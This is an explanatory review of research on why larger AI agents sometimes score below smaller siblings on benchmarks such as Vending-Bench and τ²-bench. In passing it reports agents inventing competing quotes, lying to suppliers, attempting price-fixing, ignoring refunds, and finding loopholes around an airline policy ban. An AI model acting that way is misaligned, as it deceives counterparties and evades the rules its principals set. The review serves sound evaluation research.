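A second test measured how quickly agents settle on an answer. The first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and the researchers switched the order of the two documents. The agent was allowed three tool calls. In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it.

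Positive numbers in the table mean more harm, in percentage points, except in the second row.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong answers when the wrong document came first | 15.0 | 26.0 | 33.0 | 45.5 |
| Share of runs in that test with no choice of answer (%) | 14 | 3 | 41 | 8 |
| Drop in changes of course after a dead end | 8.0 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
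| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | −2.0 | −2.0 | 43.5 | 42.0 |

The larger sibling stayed with the dead end more often in both pairs. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that larger models persist too long, but it is weak. The seven-point gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is based on about 200 questions and is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The gap between Sol and Luna could easily be due to chance. Even Opus 5 changed course in most runs, and the test measured where agents searched, not whether they answered correctly.

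The order of the documents also influenced the larger siblings more than the smaller ones, and the gap was wider here. Opus 5 seems to have checked less. When the wrong document came first, it opened the right one in 58 of 200 runs, compared with 165 for Sonnet 5, and it never gave the wrong answer after opening the right document. That fits the complaint that large agents skip tools. Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and still chose the wrong answer in 69% of them, so its errors had a different cause.

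Part of the difference between siblings comes from how willing they are to answer. The smaller models more often said that the sources conflicted and declined to choose, which the test does not count as a wrong answer. Declining can be sensible when a model has three tool calls and contradictory documents. The larger models' greater willingness to answer hurt them here, but it would help them on a benchmark that gives no credit for declining.

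Wrong suggestions from the user did not affect the larger sibling more in either pair. Neither Claude model lost accuracy, and both GPT-5.6 models lost more than 40 points.

"Sunk cost" may also be the wrong name for what the dead-end test found. People persist partly to justify their own earlier choices, but no model behaved detectably differently when Xiao and Yu described the same dead-end work as someone else's. The text in the context seems to matter more than who produced it. *Feedback That Backfires* similarly found that the text of a failed call contributed more than the error message to small models repeating the call.

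**Backup plans.** An earlier experiment, *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), compared more model sizes. It gave agents a library of 4,450 functions and 830 database questions, each with at least two solutions. When an agent called a function that would have solved the problem, the harness disabled that function and prompted the agent to try another.

Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 35.3% for Qwen2.5 72B and from 64.0% to 38.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Across two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen2.5, larger models generally scored higher with and without the failures, but they were no better at recovering. This gives reason to doubt that greater size reduces persistence with a failing plan, but no evidence that it increases it. Much of the loss did not come from persistence, since the most common failure was a search that never found the right function.

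The Qwen2.5 results had one reversal, in which the second-largest model scored below the next smaller one. Wang, Hager and colleagues read the larger model's runs and found that it tended to ignore instructions about the format of its answers, so commitment to a plan did not cause the reversal.

Agents also received impossible questions, for which every available function was wrong. Qwen2.5 72B usually kept trying, while Llama 3.3 70B gave up much more often. The two models are almost the same size, which suggests that training affects when an agent stops more than size does.

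**Studies without sibling comparisons.** Other experiments show that persistence varies greatly with the model and the situation:

- Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, had OpenAI's o4-mini divide $20 million between two company divisions. It gave a failing division $4.65 million if it had chosen that division earlier and $5.18 million if a predecessor had, the opposite of the human pattern. When the prompt cast it as an executive whose career and stock options depended on the failing division, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. An executive with those incentives might do the same without any bias.
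- *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B in any of 12 conditions, compared with about 35 points in people. The prompts stated outright that continuing had poor prospects, which an agent in the middle of a task usually has to work out for itself.
- In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted with goals about as much as people do, while other models ranged from far too persistent to too ready to switch.
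- *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changed which group of tools worked partway through a run. GPT-5.5 scored 0.06 for adapting when failed tools returned a bare error, and 0.05 when the message said that the tool was unavailable.

Some apparent persistence is closer to inattention than to weighing new evidence and rejecting it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted ready-made solutions where agents would come across them. On SWE-bench, when an agent saw the solution and didn't use it, its reasoning didn't mention the solution more than 96% of the time. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), where the rules of an environment changed during the run, agents noticed that new factors had become important more reliably than they noticed that a familiar factor's effect had reversed.

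Gemini 3 Pro is the only model with both a study of its failed plans and a smaller sibling that has sometimes outscored it. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must discover an environment's rules over a long run, includes a manual analysis of 47 of Gemini 3 Pro's failures. In 38 of them the agent settled too early on a poor strategy, and in 13 it repeated actions after being told they were invalid. Overcommitment is therefore a plausible cause of Gemini 3 Pro's failures. To explain why Gemini 3 Flash sometimes scores higher, researchers would need to analyze Flash's runs in the same way and see whether it settles on poor strategies less often.

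## Losing track of state over long runs

The remaining explanation for reversals is that larger models lose track of state. State is everything currently true about a task that the agent needs to know to act correctly. For an agent running a shop, it includes the orders it has placed, the stock on the shelves and the prices suppliers have agreed to. For an agent repairing software, it includes the files it has changed, the tests that still fail and any constraint still in force, such as an instruction to leave the database alone.

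An agent can lose track of state when its context window fills and deleting or compacting old messages removes a detail it needs a month later. Many harnesses let the agent keep notes outside the window, but notes help only if the agent rereads them, and two notes on the same subject will conflict if it updates only one. An agent can also misread a message and get the state wrong from the start, in which case more memory would not help.

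Losing track of state can explain a reversal only if the larger sibling does it more often than the smaller one. The most plausible reason would be that the larger model writes more and so fills its context window sooner.

### The original Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents stay coherent over very long runs. The benchmark comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. The agent manages a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, and directs a second agent that stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. The individual tasks are easy, but the agent has to keep doing them for up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens.

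At each turn, the model received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To compensate, it could use a scratchpad and two databases with no set size limit. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored it on net worth, which counts cash and unsold stock. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 but made no sales in at least one run.

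The results include four pairs of siblings. Each cell in the table gives the larger model's figure first.

| Larger and smaller model | Average net worth | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 Haiku | $2,218, $373 | 102, 8 | 51, 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash | $594, $572 | 35, 15 | 33, 9 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | $335, $582 | 65, 71 | 50, 57 |
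| Gemini 2.0 Pro, 2.0 Flash | $274, $338 | 25, 50 | 111, 47 |

The smaller model finished with a higher net worth in the last two pairs, but neither pair is good evidence that larger models lose track of state. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and minimum net worth are identical to the cent, so its figures probably come from a single run. It also stopped selling 86 days before its memory filled, so deleted messages can't have caused it to stop.

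GPT-4o's memory filled a week earlier than GPT-4o mini's, and its sales stopped six days earlier, as the explanation predicts. But GPT-4o was also one of the two main models that used email least. Agents order stock by email, so GPT-4o may have sold less because it ordered less. GPT-4o mini's lead is also uncertain, since only two of its five runs made money and the others failed early.

Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17 across nine models) between the day a model's memory filled and the day its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled. They concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns.

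The data are good evidence only for a narrower claim, that a growing context does not by itself explain the breakdowns. The context stops growing once memory is full, but that is also when the agent starts to lose old messages. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, five of them within 15 days. The low correlation also depends on including Gemini 2.0 Pro, and among the other eight models it is 0.81. Even that higher correlation doesn't show that full memory causes breakdowns, because a model that uses fewer tokens per simulated day will tend to fill its memory later and stop selling later.

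A separate experiment is better evidence against forgetting as the main problem. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. If it had struggled mainly because it lost messages, the larger memories should have helped. The experiment covered only one small model, with five runs per setting.

The transcripts also suggest that many breakdowns began with a misreading. For example, a supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It told the second agent to stock them and got an error, because the delivery was due later that day. Waiting or rechecking the inventory would have solved the problem.

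Agents often built on their mistakes instead of correcting them. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily emails with escalating legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived. Self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors after seeing earlier ones, may help explain why agents rarely recovered. Both models made this kind of mistake, and Haiku, the smaller one, did far worse overall.

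Taking notes did not prevent these failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad each day but never read the summaries back. Rereading notes does not always help either. The notepad in Khanal and colleagues' harness put notes into every prompt, but it helped no model on longer tasks.

### Vending-Bench 2 and model tiers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores models on their final bank balance. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries can arrive late, trusted wholesalers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. The leaderboard averages five runs per model.

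According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The leading model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515, about a quarter of that.

Larger siblings have usually earned more. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked above Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 above Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro above Gemini 3 Flash. The larger model also earned more in two later pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 and Terra $7,343. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol at $14,428, behind Astra.

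A single pair is weak evidence with so few runs. Andon Labs lists margins of ±$1,338 for GPT-5.6 Sol and ±$373 for Terra. If those are standard errors, the gap between the two models is only about 1.6 times its standard error. If they are standard deviations across the five runs, it is about 3.7 times. The larger model winning all five pairs is stronger evidence, because that would happen only about 3% of the time if tier made no difference.

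If larger models have more trouble keeping track of state, a year-long simulation should show it most clearly, so these results count against that explanation. But the results depend on more than memory. Andon Labs observes that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are also good at finding or negotiating low prices. A model will still score badly if it remembers everything but pays too much for its stock.

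### Claude Opus 4.8

Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, is the clearest case of a capable model performing badly on this benchmark. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models and made mistakes typical of much weaker ones. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left its vending machine mostly empty.

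Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, with names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". If an agent keeps two notes on the same subject and updates only one, it may later act on the old version. The rewriting also used tokens that could have gone into running the business.

Andon Labs was surprised enough to rerun the test at a lower reasoning effort. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 *System Card* (2026) gives the final balances.

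| Model | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

More effort helped Opus 4.7 and hurt Opus 4.8. Andon Labs hypothesizes that Opus 4.8 at Max wrote so much reasoning that it kept hitting the context limit, which forced more compactions and made it forget sooner. At Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at High and had more than twice as many compactions. The hypothesis is compatible with Opus 4.7 doing better at its higher setting, because Opus 4.7 at Max used only about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.8 at High.

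These results compare versions and effort settings, not sizes, so they are relevant to siblings only if the larger one writes much more.

### How compaction erodes memory

Five times the reasoning doesn't mean five times as many compactions, because the window also holds emails, tool results and other text. Suppose reasoning makes up a share r of the tokens in the original run, and compactions rise in proportion to total tokens. If reasoning grows fivefold and everything else stays the same, total tokens grow by a factor of

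5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r

This is more than 2 only if r is more than 0.25, so Andon Labs' figures are consistent if reasoning made up more than a quarter of the tokens at High effort. At 30%, for example, compactions would rise by a factor of 2.2, from 10 to 22. If the harness deleted old reasoning after every turn, the extra reasoning would add less to the window, and reasoning's share at High effort would have to be higher.

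The chance that a fact survives repeated compaction compounds like the chance of success over many steps. If the fact survives each compaction independently with probability q, it survives k of them with probability q^k.

| Chance of surviving one compaction | Chance of surviving 10 | Chance of surviving 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 35% | 10% |
| 95% | 60% | 32% |
| 99% | 90% | 80% |

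Doubling the number of compactions harms an agent's memory much more when its summaries are mediocre than when they are very good. If each compaction keeps 90% of the facts, doubling the number reduces what the agent remembers from about a third of its facts to a tenth. If each keeps 99%, the agent still remembers four-fifths after the doubling.

A year-long run probably involves far more than 22 compactions. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary of the benchmark, gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens. Andon Labs puts a model's average output at 60 to 100 million tokens per run. If both figures are right, the output would fill the window at least 870 times or so, which is more than twice per simulated day. The model would have to keep track of an order due in four days through about ten compactions, and remember which suppliers are honest through hundreds.

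At that rate, almost nothing would last the year in summaries alone. Even a fact with a 99% chance of surviving each compaction would have about a 0.02% chance of surviving all 870. The agent would have to keep long-lived facts in its notes, so duplicate and outdated notes could do more harm than the compactions.

### Other reasons for Opus 4.8's low score

Compaction can explain only part of the drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 finished $7,945 behind Opus 4.7. Lowering its effort to High recovered $2,795, about 35% of the gap. The remaining $5,150 probably has another cause, because Opus 4.8 at High and Opus 4.7 did similar amounts of reasoning.

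Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's poor results to a change in training. It had trained Opus 4.7 on business skills and on dealing with adversarial agents, then found that this contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. It removed the training for Opus 4.8, which behaved better but was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. This change fits the specific failures Andon Labs saw and can explain why Opus 4.8 trailed even at High effort, but it doesn't explain why more effort made the model worse.

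Anthropic's account has some support outside the vending simulation. The system card also reports that, without additional safeguards, Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that the missing adversarial training caused this too.

The benchmark's rules may account for some of the effect of effort. The online summary lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens. If that charge covers reasoning, an agent that thinks for longer loses simulated money even if it forgets nothing. The $2,795 difference between Opus 4.8's two scores equals the charge for about 28 million tokens. Adding the token charges back to each balance would show how much of the difference could be due to forgetting.

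### Fable 5 and Opus 5

Claude Fable 5 offers another test of the compaction hypothesis. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning effort. Its scores were similar across settings, without a jump like Opus 4.8's between Max and High, so excess reasoning is unlikely to explain its low score. Fable 5 also finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Vending-Bench Arena, where agents compete at the same location.

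Fable 5 is also the larger-tier model in the benchmark's strongest recent candidate for a reversal, this time against Opus 5. *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5. Opus 5 averaged $11,182, a record at the time, while Fable 5 is missing from a September top ten whose lowest score was $7,343. But Opus 5 came out about six weeks after Fable 5, and scores vary widely between versions even within one tier. Opus went from $10,937 at version 4.7 to $2,992 at 4.8, $11,182 at 5 and $9,235 at 5.5. Each of the first two changes is more than three times the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra.

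Opus 5's record is also weak evidence about memory. It beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, far less than the margin of error on either score. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes how Opus 5 invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers. In six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. After Opus 4.8, Anthropic said it was working on training to restore business skills without the dishonesty, so Opus 5 may have been better prepared for the task.

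However, dishonesty does not guarantee a high score. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a rival's price and tried to organise price-fixing, but it earned less than Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol won in the Arena despite paying far more in refunds than Opus 5.

Researchers could test the lost-state explanation directly by comparing what the siblings remember. The simulator has an exact record of stock, outstanding orders and agreed prices, so they could stop each model at fixed points in the year, ask it for those facts and compare its answers with the record. If a larger sibling lost money because it forgot more, its answers should become less accurate before its sales fall behind.

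### Model size and the consistency of errors

An agent that loses track of state should behave erratically across repeated runs. In one run it reads a delivery date correctly and does well, and in another it misreads the date and never recovers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of inconsistency across models and tasks. They asked whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by taking actions that serve no goal.

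They divided a model's errors into bias, the part that recurs on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. For a numerical answer scored by squared error, the division is

average squared error = bias² + variance

Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose an agent should order 100 cans. If it orders 80 every time, its average squared error is 400 and its error-incoherence is zero. If it orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half, its average squared error is also 400, but its error-incoherence is 100%. Better instructions might fix the first agent, but the second needs to become more reliable.

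Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. That fits the idea that long runs give agents more chances to lose track, though some runs may also be long because the agent lost track early on.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate incoherence by itself. The effect of size depended on the experiment, so their study doesn't establish the broader claim that larger models generally become less consistent on hard tasks.

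A larger model may be better even when its errors are more incoherent. Suppose a smaller model's orders are 20 cans too low on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Its average squared error is 500, and variance makes up 20% of that, which is its error-incoherence. If a larger model's orders are five cans too low on average, with a standard deviation of eight, its average squared error is only 89, but its error-incoherence is 72%. The larger model is more accurate and more consistent, and its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias shrank more than its variance did.

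A reversal would require the larger model to have higher total error, which error-incoherence alone can't show. Average scores can also hide changes in consistency. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and web tasks, Anthropic reports average scores of 59.3% for Opus 4.7 and 59.9% for Opus 4.8. But the share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell from 52.8% for Opus 4.7 to 48.1% for Opus 4.8. That difference is only five tasks, so it could be due to chance.

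## Reversals caused by graders, software faults and small samples

Sometimes a larger model scores lower than its smaller sibling without performing worse, so over-planning, overcommitment and lost state don't explain the gap. The grader may have rejected a good solution, the software may have failed, the run may have hit a limit, or the smaller model may have been lucky.

### Graders that reject valid solutions

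τ²-bench tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, the agent talks to a simulated customer and must follow the airline's written policy, which bans changes to basic economy bookings. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model found two ways around the ban. It cancelled the booking and made a new one for the right dates, reasoning that this was not a modification. It also upgraded the passenger to a cabin that allows changes, and then moved the flight. The grader accepted only a refusal, so both solutions failed.

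Anthropic then corrected the airline tasks and their grading. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Version | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| Corrected | 87.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

The original version did not show Opus 4.5's ten-point lead over its smaller sibling. It also put Sonnet 4.5 seven points ahead of the older Opus 4.1, but that lead disappeared after the corrections. The loopholes explain only part of these changes, because Anthropic also fixed other faults.

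It is debatable whether the grader was wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that Opus 4.5 found a better solution for the user, but an airline might reasonably object that the policy existed to prevent such solutions. Either way, the failures don't show a lack of ability, since the model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic spelled out the policy's intent. Anthropic advises against using this section of the benchmark to compare models.

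Other faults affect weak and strong models alike, which shrinks the gap between their scores. Princeton's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, the benchmark's first version, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. *SABER* (2025) found retail tasks that say to "pay with the credit card" when the customer has several. Suppose a larger model solves 80% of the 26 unaffected airline tasks and a smaller one solves 70%, and they do equally well on the 24 faulty ones. The larger model's lead across all 50 tasks is then 5.2 points instead of 10, or 2.6 tasks. If the grader also rejects three valid solutions that only the larger model finds, the smaller model scores higher.

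AgentFloor may contain a similar fault. On its tasks without tools, Gemma 4 26B scored 100% and GPT-5 scored 80%. All nine of GPT-5's failures came from one task, summarising an incident, where it paraphrased the source in technical terms that the keyword matcher missed. Karmakar and Chatterjee deny that the harness was at fault, since Gemma always passed and the much smaller Granite 4 3B scored 84%. But a keyword matcher favours models that copy the source's wording. The 84% also matches Granite's score across all five tasks without tools, so Granite could have scored as low as 20% on the incident summary.

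Correcting a benchmark usually raises scores without changing the ranking much. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958. With 19 agents, that correlation implies that an agent typically moved one or two places. Faulty tasks are therefore unlikely to turn a weak model into a leader, but they can reverse the order of models ranked next to each other, as siblings often are.

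### Refusals

A model that declines a task usually gets the same zero as one that tries and fails. Suppose a larger model solves 90% of the tasks it attempts but refuses six of the benchmark's 89 tasks, perhaps because they resemble hacking. It then scores 84% and loses to a smaller sibling that attempts everything and solves 85%.

Refusals are common enough to matter on current benchmarks. According to Terminal-Bench's notes on version 4.0, most of the remaining errors are refusals or outputs that exceed the token limit. The maintainers removed two tasks because of refusals.

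Some tests also reward behavior that a model might reasonably avoid. TechRepublic's account of Claude Opus 5's Vending-Bench record, for example, includes fabricated bids and ignored refunds. A model that paid the refunds could finish with less money even if it ran the rest of the business equally well.

### Tool formats and failed connections

Mistral Small 3.2 scored 93% on AgentFloor's single calls but 16% on two-call chains. If each call in a chain succeeded 93% of the time, the model would pass about 86% of the chains, so compounding errors can't explain the drop. Something specific to the second step went wrong in most runs. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect a format mismatch, which would lie in the tool template, the rules that convert tool calls and results into the text format a model was trained on. A template could handle the first call correctly and then garble the result the model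 needs for the second. The raw text of the failed runs would show whether this happened.

The validation run in *Beyond pass@1* appears to show a clear reversal. Before their main study, Khanal and colleagues tested their harness on 19 tasks, using models that included Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person.

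| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 60 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Scout also earned more partial credit than Maverick in all four bands. Khanal and colleagues treat Maverick's low rank as real and point out that Mistral Nemo did better on the longer tasks with one thirty-third as many parameters.

However, they also say that both Llama 4 models returned "No endpoints found" errors "throughout the full run", because the only provider their harness could use lacked capacity. Some requests must have succeeded, since both models solved some tasks. If the harness scored failed connections as failed tasks, the model with more connection errors would look less able. But "the full run" could instead mean a later attempt at the 396-task study, which dropped both models. In that case, the scores in the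 table might be sound.

The run counts don't settle this. Khanal and colleagues say they excluded 46 runs that hit usage quotas, leaving 1,322 runs over nine models. But nine models attempting 19 tasks three times in two harnesses would make only 1,026 runs. Subtracting 46 from the 1,368 runs by all 12 original models gives 1,322. The researchers don't mention excluding connection errors or say how many each model had.

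The sample would be too small even without the errors. In raw counts, Scout solved eight tasks and Maverick solved three, while Nemo's lead over Maverick on the longer tasks was two tasks out of nine. The evidence for a real difference between Scout and Maverick would be strongest if Scout solved all three of Maverick's tasks plus five more. Even then, if two equally able models got different results on five tasks, one of them would solve all five about 6% of the time by chance.

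### Limits on steps, tokens and time

A slow model can fail a task that it would have finished with a longer time limit. In 15 minutes, a model that writes 50 tokens per second can produce 45,000 tokens, and one that writes 150 per second can produce 135,000. If the solution takes 60,000 tokens, only the faster model, which is often the smaller one, can finish.

Limits on total input tokens penalise wordy models in a less obvious way. Because the harness resends the record at every turn, n turns that each add a tokens use about

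a(1 + 2 + … + n) = a × n(n + 1)/2

input tokens, ignoring the initial prompt. If Khanal and colleagues' limit of 120,000 input tokens counts every token sent, a model that adds 500 tokens per turn gets 21 turns, one that adds 1,000 gets 15, and one that adds 2,000 gets 10. The researchers estimate that software tasks lasting a person 45 to 60 minutes take an agent 15 to 25 tool calls, so the wordiest model would run out of tokens first.

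Resource limits have affected real benchmark scores. Terminal-Bench (2026) found that eight tasks in version 2.0 had resource limits too tight for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that scores on that benchmark differed by six percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources (p < 0.01).

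The smaller sibling can be the slower one. In its Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard run, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for the larger Opus 5. Sonnet sometimes ran out of time, even though every task allowed eight hours, or exceeded its output limit. These limits would have hidden some of its ability.

### How often chance reverses two siblings

Suppose a larger model would solve 63% of tasks of a certain kind in the long run, and its smaller sibling 60%. Each attempts 89 tasks once. If their results are independent, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

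√(0.63 × 0.37/89 + 0.60 × 0.40/89) ≈ 0.073

or 7.3 percentage points. The true gap of three points is only 0.41 standard errors, so the two models come out in the wrong order about 34% of the time, counting a tie as half. Over five such tests, the chance of at least one reversal is 1 − 0.66⁵, or about 87%.

Running more tasks reduces the error, but 500 tasks are still too few to separate Gemini 3 Pro from Gemini 3 Flash. The same calculation gives a standard error of 2.7 points for Pro's 1.4-point lead in Vals AI's 500-task run. If Pro's true lead were exactly 1.4 points, a new test of the same size would put Flash ahead about 30% of the time.

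These calculations treat the models as though they had taken different exams. When both attempt the same tasks, we can compare them task by task, which removes much of the luck in how hard the tasks happen to be. If only Pro solves b tasks and only Flash solves c, the gap is (b − c)/N and its standard error is roughly

√(b + c)/N

where N is the number of tasks. Pro solved seven more tasks than Flash. If Pro solved seven that Flash missed and Flash solved none that Pro missed, the standard error would be 0.5 points and Pro's lead would be convincing. If the split was 50 to 43, the standard error would be 1.9 points, larger than the lead itself.

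The second split is more typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is a model's accuracy. For the two Gemini models, that is about 1.9 points. Pairing lowers the chance of a reversal from 30% to 23% in the Gemini example and from 34% to 28% in the 89-task example. The chance of at least one reversal in five 89-task tests is still about 81%.

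A model's score on the same tasks can vary from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two randomness settings. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models to pick the most likely token each time did not remove the variation, because the software that serves a model introduces small numerical differences.

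Those differences can decide whether an agent succeeds. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same issue had identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the issue. Longer tasks give such differences more chances to grow. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs of one model on a task spanning several business applications scored from 0 to 19 points out of 28.

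Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it takes about nine runs per model to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. By the same method, detecting the 1.4-point Gemini gap would take about 18 runs per model. Stronger models may need fewer, because results vary less when a model solves nearly every task, and none of the three models they tested averaged above 64%.

Repeating runs works best when combined with pairing. Wang gives the example of a model that solves half of the 164 questions in HumanEval, a coding test.

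| Method | Smallest gap significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| One run, unpaired | 11 points |
| Many runs, unpaired | 8 points |
| One run, paired | 8 points |
| Many runs, paired | 2–4 points |

Running each task more times can't fully make up for having too few tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs each agent at least five times per task, but *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* found that 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs on the benchmark's leaderboard were too close to separate. According to the analysis, the cause was the small number of tasks, since agents were fairly consistent across attempts.

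### Picking out striking pairs

People usually find reversals by scanning tables of results, which makes it easier to mistake luck for evidence. Suppose there were 20 pairs of equally able siblings, with every model expected to solve 60% of 89 tasks. If the paired standard error were 5.2 points, the largest lead for any smaller sibling would average about 10 points. Reported alone, that lead would be close to significant at the 5% level, even though no smaller model was better. Allowing for all 20 comparisons raises the gap needed for significance to about 16 points.

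Inkling Small's 4.6-point lead over Inkling is a real example. Wang's rule gives a paired standard error of about 1.8 points, so two equally able models would differ by at least that much, in either direction, only about 1% of the time. But the pair stood out from a table of 88 results. If the table held ten pairs of equally able siblings, the chance that at least one smaller model would lead by that much would be about 5%.

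Choosing the pair of models with the most striking reversal also tends to choose the pair in which the smaller model was luckiest, so its lead will tend to shrink when the pair is run again. The remedy is to judge the pair only on the new runs.

### Checking a reversal

Five checks, starting with the cheapest, would catch most of these problems.

1. Read the trajectories of the tasks that only the smaller sibling solved. They should show whether the larger one made a mistake, refused, lost its connection, hit a limit or had a valid solution rejected. It is also worth seeing whether a few tasks produce the whole gap. In one comparison in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a configuration led by 0.054 on a family of tasks, with an advantage of 0.300 on a single task. The smaller model's successes need reading too, in case it copied a published fix. Cursor, which makes a coding tool,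 prevents this by removing a project's history before the run and blocking most internet access. GPT-5.6 Luna's lead over Sol on SWE-Bench Pro disappeared in a version that stopped agents from copying answers.

2. Repeat the runs. Both siblings should attempt the same tasks several times, and the analysis should compare them task by task. Researchers should choose the number of runs in advance, based on the smallest gap they care about, so that they don't stop as soon as the result looks interesting.

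3. Swap harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. It reached 95% after researchers fixed the grading and used a less restrictive harness. One of the faults was a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* attributes much of the gain to the new harness. Both siblings' scores should also come from the same tester. Vals AI measured Opus 4.5 at 55.2% on a finance test, while Anthropic got 61.1% with the same settings.

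4. Equalise the budgets. Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran tasks with far more time and computing power than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. The same approach works for two siblings. If the larger one wins once neither hits a limit, the original result was about speed or cost, which may still matter to a buyer.

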